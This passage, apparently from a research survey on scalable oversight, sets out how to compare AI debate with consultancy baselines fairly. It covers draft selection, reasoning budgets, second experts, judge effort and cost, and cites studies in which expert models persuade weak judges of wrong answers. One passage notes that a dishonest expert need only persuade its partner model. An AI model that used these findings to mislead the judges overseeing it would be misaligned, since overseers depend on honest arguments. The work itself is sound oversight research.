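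Experts may not follow the reasoning setting exactly, just as Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded its word limits, so it is safer to measure how much reasoning they actually used. A study should report the average number of reasoning tokens per speech, separately for each protocol and for right and wrong answers, and the share of speeches that hit the cap. Readers can then see how much the totals differ.

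Suppose each expert uses 2,000 reasoning tokens per speech. A three-round debate then uses 12,000 and a consultancy 6,000. Matching the totals means giving the consultant 4,000 per speech or each debater 1,000. As with best-of-N, either choice can affect the comparison. A consultant with more reasoning tokens may become better at misleading the judge, but it might also notice that its answer is wrong and argue less convincingly. Khan's test of the thinking step measured persuasiveness, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

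Best-of-N sampling and hidden reasoning also compete for the same token budget. With 4,800 tokens for a speech, an expert could write 16 drafts of 300 tokens each, including reasoning, or reason for more than 4,000 tokens and write one argument. The first option selects drafts that the scoring model rates highly, while the second doesn't use the scoring model's feedback. A comparison that reports only total tokens would treat the two options as equal.

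### Running each protocol at several values of N

Since no single N is neutral, a fair comparison should run every protocol at several values of N and report accuracy at each. Values of 1, 4 and 16 are enough to show whether accuracy rises or falls with N in debate and in consultancy. For a three-round session, this takes 126 drafts for debate and 63 for consultancy, not counting drafts rejected for length. Best-of-16 alone would take 96 and 48, so including the two smaller values adds only 31% more drafts.

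The experts' temperature should stay the same throughout, so that the curve reflects only selection. Drafts of the opening speeches can be reused across values of N, because the first four of 16 drafts are a valid set for best-of-4. Later speeches need new drafts at each N because they respond to the speeches already selected.

Human judges are too expensive to use at every point on the curve, and a person cannot judge the same question twice without remembering it. A reasonable compromise is to use model judges at every point and human judges only at 1 and 16 drafts. Repeating one point with a different scoring model would show whether the result depends on matching the scorer to the judge.

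For consultancy, the team should report accuracy at each point separately for consultants with the right answer and those with the wrong one, because a judge who believes almost everyone can still average 54%. The team should also count concessions in both protocols. With reasoning models, it should hold the effort setting fixed while N changes, then repeat at least one value of N at a second setting.

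If debate leads at every value of N, the choice of N affects only the size of the lead. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how strongly the experts' arguments are selected for persuasiveness, and the report should give the value of N where the ranking changes.

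## Giving the single-expert baseline a second expert

Even when debate and the single-expert baseline draw the same number of drafts for each speech, debate has a second expert, and its judge hears a case for both answers. Either difference could raise accuracy even if the experts never replied to each other. Adding a second consultant to the baseline to argue for the other answer removes both differences, so if debate still does better, the replies are the likely reason.

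### Three baselines between one expert and a debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added the second consultant in stages. Their experts were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate studies. The experts argued over 433 hard QuALITY questions, each speaking twice, and the judge could not read the stories. The team compared debate with three baselines:

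- Single consultancy is the usual 50/50 form with one consultant.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears two separate single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer. The judge states a probability after each, and the average decides the verdict.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

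Ensembling helps most when a judge is too trusting. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in the right answer after hearing a consultant argue for it, and 65% confident in the wrong answer after hearing a consultant argue for that one. The judge believes both consultants, so single consultancy scores one success and one failure. The ensemble averages the right answer's probability across the two sessions, 80% and 35%, to get 57.5%, so its verdict is correct.

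The table gives judge accuracy, averaged over all stages of the experts' training. The last two columns split the questions by whether the debater model, before its final stage of training, chose the right answer when it could pick a side. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

| Protocol | Speeches per question | Verdicts per question | All questions | Model picked the right answer | Model picked the wrong answer |
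|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 | 1 | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4 | 2 | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 4 | 1 | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 4 | 1 | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Moving from single to ensembled consultancy adds four points. This gain comes from hearing a case for both answers, partly because the judge's excess trust cancels out. Double consultancy adds three more because the judge can compare the two cases side by side. The number of speeches stays the same, so extra text cannot explain this gain. Debate adds the last two points, and its format differs from double consultancy only in that the experts can answer each other.

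A second expert therefore accounts for about seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. The gain from ensembling would probably be larger with a judge that trusts the consultant more. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, whereas the team fine-tuned theirs to expect the consultant to be right only half the time.

The gap between debate and double consultancy comes almost entirely from questions where the model picked the wrong answer. These questions matter most for oversight, but there are only about 147 of them. An accuracy near 64% on that many questions has a standard error of about four points, so the 3.7-point gap is only suggestive.

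### What training does to the comparison

The experts in this study also trained to win. They first imitated transcripts from earlier studies, then learned from their own sessions, with a higher reward for speeches that left the judge more confident in their side. Debaters trained by debating copies of themselves, while consultants trained alone.

Both kinds of expert became more persuasive with training. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the share of consultancies in which the judge believed the consultant rose from 36% to about 50%. Debate training also raised the judge's accuracy by four points (p < 10<sup>-6</sup>), but none of the three consultancy baselines showed a detectable gain. The paper plots accuracy at each stage but doesn't list the values, so the averages in the table are the best figures for comparing accuracy across protocols.

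The speeches changed in ways that fit this result. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before self-play. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' tactics also worked on an ordinary GPT-4o judge they had not trained against. Across the stages of training, the correlation between their win rates with this judge and with the training judge was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

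Arnesen and colleagues meant the last step in the table, the gap between debate and double consultancy, to measure the value of rebuttal. But the experts in double consultancy had trained to persuade a judge on their own, and they quoted less, so the gap also includes the effect of their training.

A further experiment with one-turn sessions helps to separate the effects of training and rebuttal. With one turn there is no rebuttal, so debate and double consultancy differ only in how the experts were trained. Before self-play, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, every version of the debaters gave the judge higher accuracy than any version of the consultants, and the difference was significant except against the final consultants. One-turn debates also gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates. The two-point gap in the main experiment is therefore probably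 due to training, and rebuttal added little or nothing on these questions with an 8B model as the expert.

A team that wants to measure rebuttal alone should use the same experts in both conditions and change only whether the opponent's speeches are hidden. If it wants to know which protocol is the better training method, each protocol should train its own experts, as here, but the result should not count as evidence about rebuttal.

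### Showing people both sides

Human judges may not use a second argument the way a fine-tuned model does. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then again after a conversation with a language model. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the team chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers. The researchers liken this condition to double consultancy, though the free conversation makes it a hybrid.

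People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 69% of the time. The difference was not significant, and neither group did better than the model's initial answers, which were right 75% of the time.

The arguments helped when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although this analysis was exploratory. The researchers found no corresponding loss when it was right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, it would amount to about 16 points on those questions. In that case, a second argument would help much more when the expert is unreliable.

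Participants who saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Their average Brier score, a measure of error in stated probabilities, was 0.376, against 0.329 for the others (p = 0.006). The researchers think the others did better because they trusted the model more and it was so often right. They also note that people spent a median of about seven minutes per question and had no outside sources to check. The experiment did not include a debate condition, so it cannot show whether replies would have helped.

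### A critic instead of a second advocate

In the experiments above, the second expert always defends the other answer. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may instead agree with the first expert, called the proposer. The judge decides whether the proposer's solution is right. In the baseline, the proposer defends the same solution with no critic.

The team used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests decide whether a solution is right, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. Their score is macro-F1, which weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In the table, the solve rate is the share of problems each model solved alone, and the last column is debate's lead over consultancy.

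| Task | Expert | Judge | Expert's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

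The first three leads are statistically significant and the last two are not. The leads on logic are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles, and their 95% intervals run from about 6 points to more than 22. The two null results don't rule out an effect, since the team could have missed a gain smaller than three to five points.

On the three successful pairings, debate mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions the judge rejected hardly changed. The critic on these pairings was better at spotting wrong solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. On the other two pairings, the critic and that judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add.

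The judges in those two pairings also checked the problem themselves less often in debate. The team reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share that showed such signs fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where debate helped, the share was 88% or more under both protocols.

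The researchers hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both conditions failed together on the same two pairings, so the results cannot show whether either one alone would be enough. The logic puzzles are also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability.

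### Removing the rebuttals and adding a second consultant

The team found that rebuttals barely matter by giving the judge only the solution and the critic's first response. On the three successful pairings, the judge's scores were statistically indistinguishable from those in full debate, and the verdicts matched on 94–99% of questions. The researchers conclude that one independent critique provides nearly all of the benefit with less compute, at least when the aim is a verdict and not training.

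They also used the first pairing to test how much the result depended on the judge. In one test, they replaced the judge with a model as large as the expert. In another, they removed the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 as a percentage.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
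|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

Scores with a critic barely moved, while consultancy improved by almost 13 points between the first row and the last. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 1.9, and the remaining lead is not significant. The judge is no longer weak in the last two rows, but it is in the second, where changing the prompt alone halved debate's lead. The team treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. But no single prompt suits every judge. The simpler version lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge more often returned verdicts in the wrong format.

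The table also helps test whether extra compute explains debate's lead. Full consultancy includes the solution and two speeches defending it. The version with one critique has the same solution and a single speech, yet it scored 15 points higher with the original prompt and 7 points higher with the simpler one. The critic also decides privately whether it agrees, which adds some compute, but the judge has fewer speeches to read. For this pairing, an independent check helped more than additional speeches by the proposer.

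The researchers tested this more directly on the two Qwen pairings by adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first consultant's work. The judge gave a verdict on each solution.

| Pairing | One consultant | Two consultants | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 69.5 | 71.7 | +2.1 (−1.5 to +5.6), p = 0.24 |
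| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 69.4 | 63.8 | −5.6 (−9.2 to −2.2), p = 0.003 |

The team calls this test preliminary and has not repeated it on the logic puzzles. It concludes that a second consultant does not close the gap to debate on either pairing. That is true of the first pairing, where two consultants still scored about 12 points below debate. On the second, debate had no lead before the second consultant was added, and the result shows instead that more one-sided advocacy can confuse a weak judge.

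This design also differs from double consultancy as Arnesen and colleagues defined it, because the consultants choose their own answers and may agree. If two experts with a solve rate of 73.7% succeeded or failed independently, both would be right on 54% of problems and both wrong on another 7%. They would agree on more than 60% of problems, and probably on more in practice, since copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. When both argued for a wrong solution, the judge would hear nobody argue against it. The test controls for the compute a second expert uses, but not for the benefit of hearing opposing arguments.

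### When double consultancy beats debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a full double consultancy on questions where the judge sees everything. The two experts were different models, and the researchers kept only questions that exactly one expert answered correctly. This left 620 cases from three very difficult multiple-choice datasets: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

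In debate, both experts defended their original answers for five rounds. In double consultancy, each wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's. In the third protocol, disagreement resolution, the experts were told to cooperate. In each turn, they identified the point their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge then read the transcript. The table gives average accuracy across the datasets and judges.

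| Experts | Judge alone | Stronger expert alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Double consultancy beat debate by nearly eight points on average and in 8 of the 12 combinations of experts, dataset and judge, though the paper emphasizes disagreement resolution's 12.9-point lead over debate. The paper's claim that the two interactive protocols generally do better than double consultancy is true of disagreement resolution, which won in 9 of the 12 combinations, but not of debate. Since exactly one expert was right, picking one of their answers at random would have scored 50%, so these judges got almost nothing from the debates beyond the two candidate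 answers.

The same judges did better with the same experts in double consultancy, where the experts didn't respond to each other. Debate's poor result therefore probably came from the exchange itself making the transcripts harder to judge, rather than from weak judges or hard questions. However, the debaters had a limit of 150 words per argument, and the description of double consultancy gives none, so matching the number of turns may not have matched the amount of text.

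Always trusting the stronger expert would have beaten all three protocols on average. Because that strategy depends on one expert being right more often, the researchers compared debate with disagreement resolution again on a subset in which each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. They did not report double consultancy on this subset, though that would have been a useful test.

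### Discussion without a judge

In disagreement resolution, the judge hardly matters. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The protocol is therefore about as accurate as two models talking to each other. As with any group discussion between models, the question is whether talking works better than collecting independent answers.

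Huang and colleagues found that discussion did no better than majority voting when both used the same number of responses. That comparison favors discussion, because each model in a discussion also has to read what the others wrote. If three models answer and then discuss for two more rounds, they write nine responses. In each of the later rounds, every model reads the three responses from the round before, which adds up to 18 responses' worth of reading. At the GPT-4o prices listed in the disagreement-resolution paper, an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, so the reading costs as much as writing 4.5 more responses. The same money would pay for a vote among 13 independent answers instead of nine.

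If tokens read and tokens written count equally, the vote could have 27 answers for the same total number of tokens. This calculation leaves out hidden reasoning and the question itself, which every call has to read. When models reason at length, reading is a smaller share of the total, because participants see each other's answers but not the reasoning behind them.

The disagreement-resolution results suggest where discussion can still win. On GPQA, the discussing experts beat the stronger expert alone in all four combinations, by 6 to 12 points. They never did on SuperGPQA, and on Humanity's Last Exam they did in one combination, by about one point. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the pair's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was 38–39%, while Claude alone was right on 64% of those questions. GPT-4o had apparently talked Claude out of many correct answers.

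The better-performing pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, gave more accurate confidence estimates when they kept or switched to the correct answer. Discussion seems to help when at least one expert recognizes the better argument, and to hurt when an expert gives up a correct answer too easily.

A vote between the two original answers would always be tied, because the researchers kept only questions on which the experts disagreed. A fair vote would need more samples from each expert, up to the number of responses in the discussion. If the discussion ended after one turn, for example, each expert would give two answers. The paper's baselines do not include such a vote, so the gain on GPQA may come partly from extra sampling.

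Agreement between experts is also a weaker safeguard than the one debate aims to provide. The researchers assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat either protocol. But in disagreement resolution, a dishonest expert only has to persuade the other expert, because the judge almost always accepts whatever they agree on.

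### The extra reading that a second expert brings

Double consultancy closely matches debate. Both protocols use two experts and the same number of speeches and, with equal word limits, give the judge the same amount of text. Debate takes slightly more compute because debaters have to read each other's speeches and consultants do not.

Adding a second expert to single consultancy doubles the judge's reading unless each speech is half as long. Arnesen and colleagues gave every expert two speeches, so their judge read four in ensembled and double consultancy but two in single consultancy. Some of the four-point gain from ensembling may come from the evidence in the extra speeches rather than from hearing the other side. Having a single consultant give four speeches would test this, although the extra length may add little if later speeches mostly repeat earlier ones, as the trained consultants'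 did.

With human judges, ensembled consultancy also needs two people per question, one for each session, and a study must count both people's time. Double consultancy needs only one person because it requires a single verdict.

A study that can run only two conditions should choose its baseline according to its claim. To show that debate improves on asking one expert, it can use single consultancy, provided it reports the additional reading and compute that debate requires. To show that opposition between experts helps, it should use double consultancy, with the experts assigned to opposite answers and the same word limits and draft selection as in debate. When experts choose their own answers, the equivalent baseline is a solution with one independent critique, and full debate has to beat that to justify the extra reading and compute its rebuttals require.

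## Measuring and matching the judge's effort

A second expert usually gives the judge more to read, but word count is a poor measure of the judge's effort. One person may read a transcript once and decide, while another rereads it, compares quotations and writes questions. A model judge may answer at once or reason for thousands of tokens first. If judges work harder under one protocol, the extra effort alone may raise its score.

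### What to record for human judges

A study with human judges can record three things:

- active reading time, which counts reading, scrolling and typing but not breaks
- time to verdict, from opening the question to submitting an answer
- the number of questions the judge asks, in protocols that allow them

Active time is the most useful measure, because time to verdict can include long gaps. In the study by Michael and colleagues, participants could take their turns whenever they liked, although the team also set aside shared hours. In one published debate, the judge apologises for having overlooked part of the debaters' arguments "last week". Measuring from the first turn to the last would have counted that gap as effort.

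Transcripts of equal length may take different amounts of time to judge. A debate judge has to match each reply to the claim it answers, whereas a consultancy judge has to work out what the consultant might be leaving out. The display also affects the judge's effort. Michael's interface listed the quotations in story order beside the debate, and Khan's interface highlighted verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. A team that improves the display for one protocol should improve it for the others.

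Published reading speeds give a lower limit on the time a judge needs to read a transcript. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies put silent reading in English at about 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At those speeds, a 900-word transcript takes three and a half to four minutes. If the experts wrote to Khan's target lengths instead of the limits, the transcript would be about 600 words and take about two and a half minutes.

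Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgements in total, an average of at least nine minutes each if the hours cover all of them. The paper does not break the hours down, but it does give counts for most of the judgements:

| Phase | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Seven trial experiments | 2,362 |
| Main experiment | 953 |
| Unaided judges, with no transcript | 480 |
| Experiment with weaker experts | 519 |
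| Training and selection, if all 30 recruits finished | 1,440 |
| Not assigned to a phase | about 720 |

If the thousand hours cover only the trials and the main experiment, the average is 18 minutes. The unaided judgements presumably took much less time, and if they took one minute each, the average for the others would rise to about ten minutes. The hours may also include one or two hours of paid practice per judge in giving accurate confidence levels, but excluding it would lower the nine-minute average by less than half a minute.

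If judges spent roughly nine minutes on a 900-word transcript, reading it once took about 40% of that time. They also had to write an explanation of each verdict, and in live sessions they waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. Matching word limits therefore controls less than half of the judge's time, and the rest could differ between protocols.

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues report the minutes per verdict for each protocol. Both found a ten-point lead for debate with human experts or human judges, but without the times, readers cannot tell whether debate's judges also spent longer.

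### Practice, skill and perceived difficulty

Judges differ in skill, so a protocol could look better because stronger judges happened to use it more. In Michael's human debates, every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, while the average was 84%. The team checked for this effect with a statistical model that gives each judge a separate skill level. Debate still led consultancy, but the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.0487).

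When regular feedback sessions began, the judges had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to judge consultancies. The sessions then focused on consultancy and AI experts, which may have narrowed the difference in experience.

Khan and colleagues controlled practice better. Each recruit judged 24 training questions, six for each of the four protocol versions, and saw the right answer after each question. In the later experiments, every judge worked on every protocol, and the team varied the pairing of questions with protocols from judge to judge. Judges got no further feedback on their answers, so they had less chance to improve at one protocol during the experiment.

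Judges in both studies said that debate was easier to judge than consultancy. In Khan's survey, 75% of the 16 respondents said so and 19% saw no difference. They answered before the team introduced word limits, when debates were probably longer, so the extra reading does not seem to have made debate feel harder. Michael's judges agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

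Easier judging may save time, but it may also encourage judges to check less. The survey cannot distinguish these effects, and its questions covered debates and consultancies that the judges had seen while the experts and prompts kept changing. A better test would collect a difficulty rating after each verdict and compare it with the time spent and the result.

Effort also affects how long judges are willing to continue. Michael and colleagues set the score penalty for another round low enough that a judge at 90% confidence would benefit from a gain of only two points. They suspect that judges still stopped too early because another round took time and effort. Judges earned the same hourly pay whatever their score, so the penalty may have mattered less to them than the extra work.

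### Time limits and equal-time baselines

A time limit can apply to reading the source text or to judging. Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds to skim the story in their 2022 debates. This controlled how much judges could learn without the experts, but it did not equalise the total time they spent on each question.

At 238 words a minute, a judge can read about 360 words in 90 seconds, or 7% of a 5,000-word story. That is twice the share revealed in Michael's human debates, and skimming would cover more. Michael's debaters chose their quotations carefully, so the smaller share may have been more useful. Still, Michael and colleagues suggest that Parrish's judges may have learned enough from skimming to pay little attention to the arguments.

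An equal-time baseline would show whether a protocol uses the judge's time well. If judges spend nine minutes on a debate, other judges could spend nine minutes on the same question without experts. If they had access to the story, they could read about 2,200 words of it, or more than 40% of a typical story. This baseline would be much harder to beat than Khan's unaided judges.

Access to the story is a sensible baseline when a team wants to save time on documents that people could read themselves. It is less suitable when the hidden story stands for knowledge that the judge could never acquire. On mathematics or programming tasks, where the judge sees the whole problem, the equivalent baseline lets the judge work alone for the same length of time. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' first answers before showing them any arguments, but those answers alone do not show what the judges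 could have done with the extra time.

### Finished transcripts and live questions

In consultancy, questioning the expert is part of the judge's job, so a consultancy judge may do more work than a debate judge who only reads. Khan and colleagues controlled for this by running each protocol in two versions:

| Version | Who asks questions during the session | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
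| Debate, finished transcript | Nobody | Human |
| Consultancy, finished transcript | GPT-4-Turbo | Human |
| Debate, live | Human | Human |
| Consultancy, live | Human | Human |

The human judge has the same tasks under debate and consultancy. With finished transcripts, the judge reads three rounds and gives a verdict, and in the live versions the judge can also write two messages. The comparison is therefore fair within each version. Comparing a finished debate with a live consultancy would give the consultancy judge extra work, and comparing a live debate with a finished consultancy would favour debate.

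Debate did better in both versions, and judges of finished and live debates were equally accurate. The team found this surprising, since a live judge's questions should steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. It also found no significant difference between the two versions in a closer comparison of judges' results, so it combined them for that analysis.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from questions. If the 953 judgements were split evenly among the four conditions, each had about 238. With accuracy near 88%, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions of debate is about six percentage points either way, before allowing for the repeated questions. A live debate also takes one to two minutes longer, because the system generates the second and third rounds while the judge waits.

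In a test on 400 questions, having GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters on the judge's behalf did not improve any model judge's accuracy and tended to lower it. Kenton and colleagues therefore left judge questions out of their debates but kept them in consultancy.

When judges read finished transcripts, their own questions no longer affect the comparison, but the consultancy results depend on the model that asks questions in their place. In Khan's experiment with weaker experts, the same model was both consultant and questioner, so both became weaker together. Judges of consultancies may then have seen arguments that were less misleading but also questions that were less probing. To test the effect of the consultant's skill, a team should keep the questioner the same.

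### What a model judge uses

Model judges don't tire or take breaks, and an experimenter can count their work exactly. The count should include the questions they ask in consultancy. Under Khan's word limits, a judge reads up to 300 words of argument to write its first question and up to 600 to write its second. The table gives the total expert words a judge reads in a three-round session if it rereads the transcript for every call, excluding the judge's own questions.

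| Judge's work | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | 0 | 900 |
| One verdict | 900 | 900 |
| Questions and one verdict | 900 | 1,800 |
| Questions and one verdict in each answer order | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Questions and three verdicts in each answer order | 5,400 | 6,300 |

With one verdict, the consultancy judge reads twice as much as the debate judge, even though the two final transcripts are equally long. The ratio falls as the number of verdicts rises. This extra reading does not explain debate's lead, because the consultancy judge does it and consultancy lost.

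Kenton and colleagues compared judges told to reason step by step before answering with judges told to give only an answer. Reasoning either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that weaker judges who rely on their own reasoning may disregard the experts' better reasoning.

These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may benefit more. Either way, experimenters have to log how much the judge reasons, because identical settings do not guarantee identical work. One judge that Elasky and colleagues tested checked the problem itself far less often in debate than in consultancy, although it had the same freedom to reason under both protocols.

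Examples in the prompt also add to the judge's reading. Khan and colleagues found that two to four sample debates with the right answers improved GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by up to six points but made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. Each sample could be up to 1,600 tokens long, so four could hold more than five times as much text as the 900-word transcript being judged. Kenton's team gave its judges six examples and saw no significant improvement. If a study uses examples, consultancy judges should get the same number of sample consultancies, since sample debates would teach them a different task.

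### Judging in both answer orders

Khan's model judges read each debate in both answer orders to offset their preference for one position. The debate text did not mention the debaters' names or letters, so the team could reuse it, and swapping the order doubled the judge's compute but not the experts'. Live sessions did mention them, so the team had to run a new debate for the other order.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether judging each question in both answer orders was worth the extra compute. It did not significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced variation. Their judges often had a position bias, which was larger in debate than under the other protocols, and judging in both orders did not remove the bias itself. They conclude that putting the right answer in a random position is enough.

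The two teams' advice is easier to reconcile once their single-order tests are compared. Kenton and colleagues report, after asking Khan's team, that Khan's single-order test always put the correct answer first. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 65% when it comes second. A test that always puts the correct answer first would measure 85% accuracy. Judging in both orders would give 75%, as would a random order on average. Adding the second order therefore corrects a large error if the correct answer always came first, but only reduces noise if the order was already random.

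Kenton's both-order test generated new debates for the reverse order, which doubled the experts' compute as well as the judge's. A random order uses less compute and is the better choice when a study has many questions. With few questions, the same transcript is worth judging in both orders, provided that every protocol gets the same treatment. If only debate were judged in both orders, its results would be less noisy than consultancy's, and any remaining imbalance in answer position would affect only consultancy.

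### Repeated verdicts from one model

A judge can also read the same transcript several times and take the majority verdict. Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo on 400 questions. In debate, three votes raised accuracy by about four percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, accuracy fell by up to half a percentage point, or two questions, which could easily be chance.

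These figures imply that a single vote was right about 79% of the time in debate. If the three votes had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time instead of 83%. Most of the judge's errors evidently recur each time it reads the transcript, so extra votes correct only those that vary between readings.

Repeated votes can also make a trusting judge more trusting. Suppose a judge believes consultants with the right answer 90% of the time and those with the wrong answer 82% of the time, so its accuracy is 54%. With three independent votes, the majority believes them 97% and 91% of the time. Accuracy falls to about 53% because belief in the wrong consultants rises more than belief in the right ones.

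Using three votes for both protocols is fair, but it widens debate's lead by more than four points. Using three votes for debate alone would produce almost the same lead, since consultancy gained nothing from them. But that result is specific to this judge and these transcripts, and a team cannot know it before giving both protocols the extra votes.

### Pooling verdicts from several people

Pooling human verdicts had a larger effect. In Khan's main experiment, between four and eight people judged each question under each protocol. The team calculated how accurate the judges' combined verdicts would have been, averaging over every possible group of each size. The most successful methods added up the judges' stated confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. Debate's accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and was highest with six verdicts.

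Accuracy under the other protocols also rose, by up to ten points, but debate stayed ahead. Comparing six pooled debate verdicts with a single consultancy verdict would therefore exaggerate debate's lead. The gain is also uncertain because the experiment had only 47 questions, so each question accounted for about two points of accuracy.

Pooling verdicts multiplies both the judges' time and the number of arguments the system generates. At nine minutes each, six verdicts take nearly an hour. The system generated a separate transcript for every judge, so six debate verdicts used six debates, or 1,728 candidate arguments under the best-of-16 settings. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling helped by evening out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

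In consultancy, pooling also means that the judges have nearly always heard a case for both answers between them, as in ensembled consultancy. Each session assigned the consultant's answer at random, so the chance that six consultants on the same question all defended the same answer was 3%. Hearing both cases may explain why pooling improved consultancy with people, while repeated votes on one transcript did not improve it with models.

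If several people judge the same transcript, researchers can see how much of the gain from pooling comes from the judges. If each person then judges a different transcript, as Khan's team had them do, researchers can see how much the extra arguments add. In consultancy, the consultant should also argue the same side throughout a pool, unless researchers want to measure the benefit of hearing both sides.

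Asking for another verdict only when the first judge is unsure would take less effort. With finished debates, Khan and colleagues found that discarding verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. The other 35% could go to a second person. The same threshold may trigger fewer extra verdicts in consultancy if consultancy judges are overconfident, so a fair comparison would either fix the total number of extra verdicts or report how many each protocol used.

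### Fixing and logging the effort

A study can match the judge's effort as follows:

1. **Choose the task.** Decide whether judges read finished transcripts or ask questions, and use the same version for every protocol. If a model asks the questions, keep it the same throughout.
2. **Match the people.** Give every judge the same amount of practice with each protocol. Have each judge work under all of them, but never on the same question twice.
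3. **Fix the effort per verdict.** For people, set a time limit and ask for the same written explanation. For models, fix the prompt, the reasoning setting, the number of examples, the number of votes and the treatment of answer order.
4. **Log what judges use.** Record active minutes and questions for people, and record all calls, tokens read and reasoning tokens for models. Report them separately for each protocol and for right and wrong verdicts.
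5. **Match extra verdicts.** Allow repeated or pooled verdicts only if every protocol gets the same number, and report accuracy with one verdict as well. State whether the verdicts share a transcript.

A single time limit can favour one protocol, just as a single number of rounds can. Three minutes is too short for most people to finish a 900-word transcript, while a very long limit does not control for differences in effort. Testing two limits, such as four and eight minutes, would show whether the ranking of protocols depends on the time allowed. Judges should get their limits at random, because people tend to spend longer on hard questions, and slow verdicts may be less accurate because the questions were harder.

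Testing debate and consultancy at both limits gives four conditions. With 600 verdicts in each and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 4.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if judges share questions. The 2,400 verdicts would take at most 240 hours, about a quarter of the time Khan's judges spent. With 21 judges, each would see about 114 questions, fewer than the 200 the team found suitable for human experiments.

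## Comparing accuracy at equal cost

A team can compare protocols at equal cost by putting a price on each resource, adding up the total and comparing the accuracy that each protocol reaches for the same money. This helps the team decide whether a protocol that is four points more accurate but uses twice the compute is the better one. Logging every resource doesn't settle that question, and neither does matching resources one at a time, because debate and consultancy use them in different proportions.

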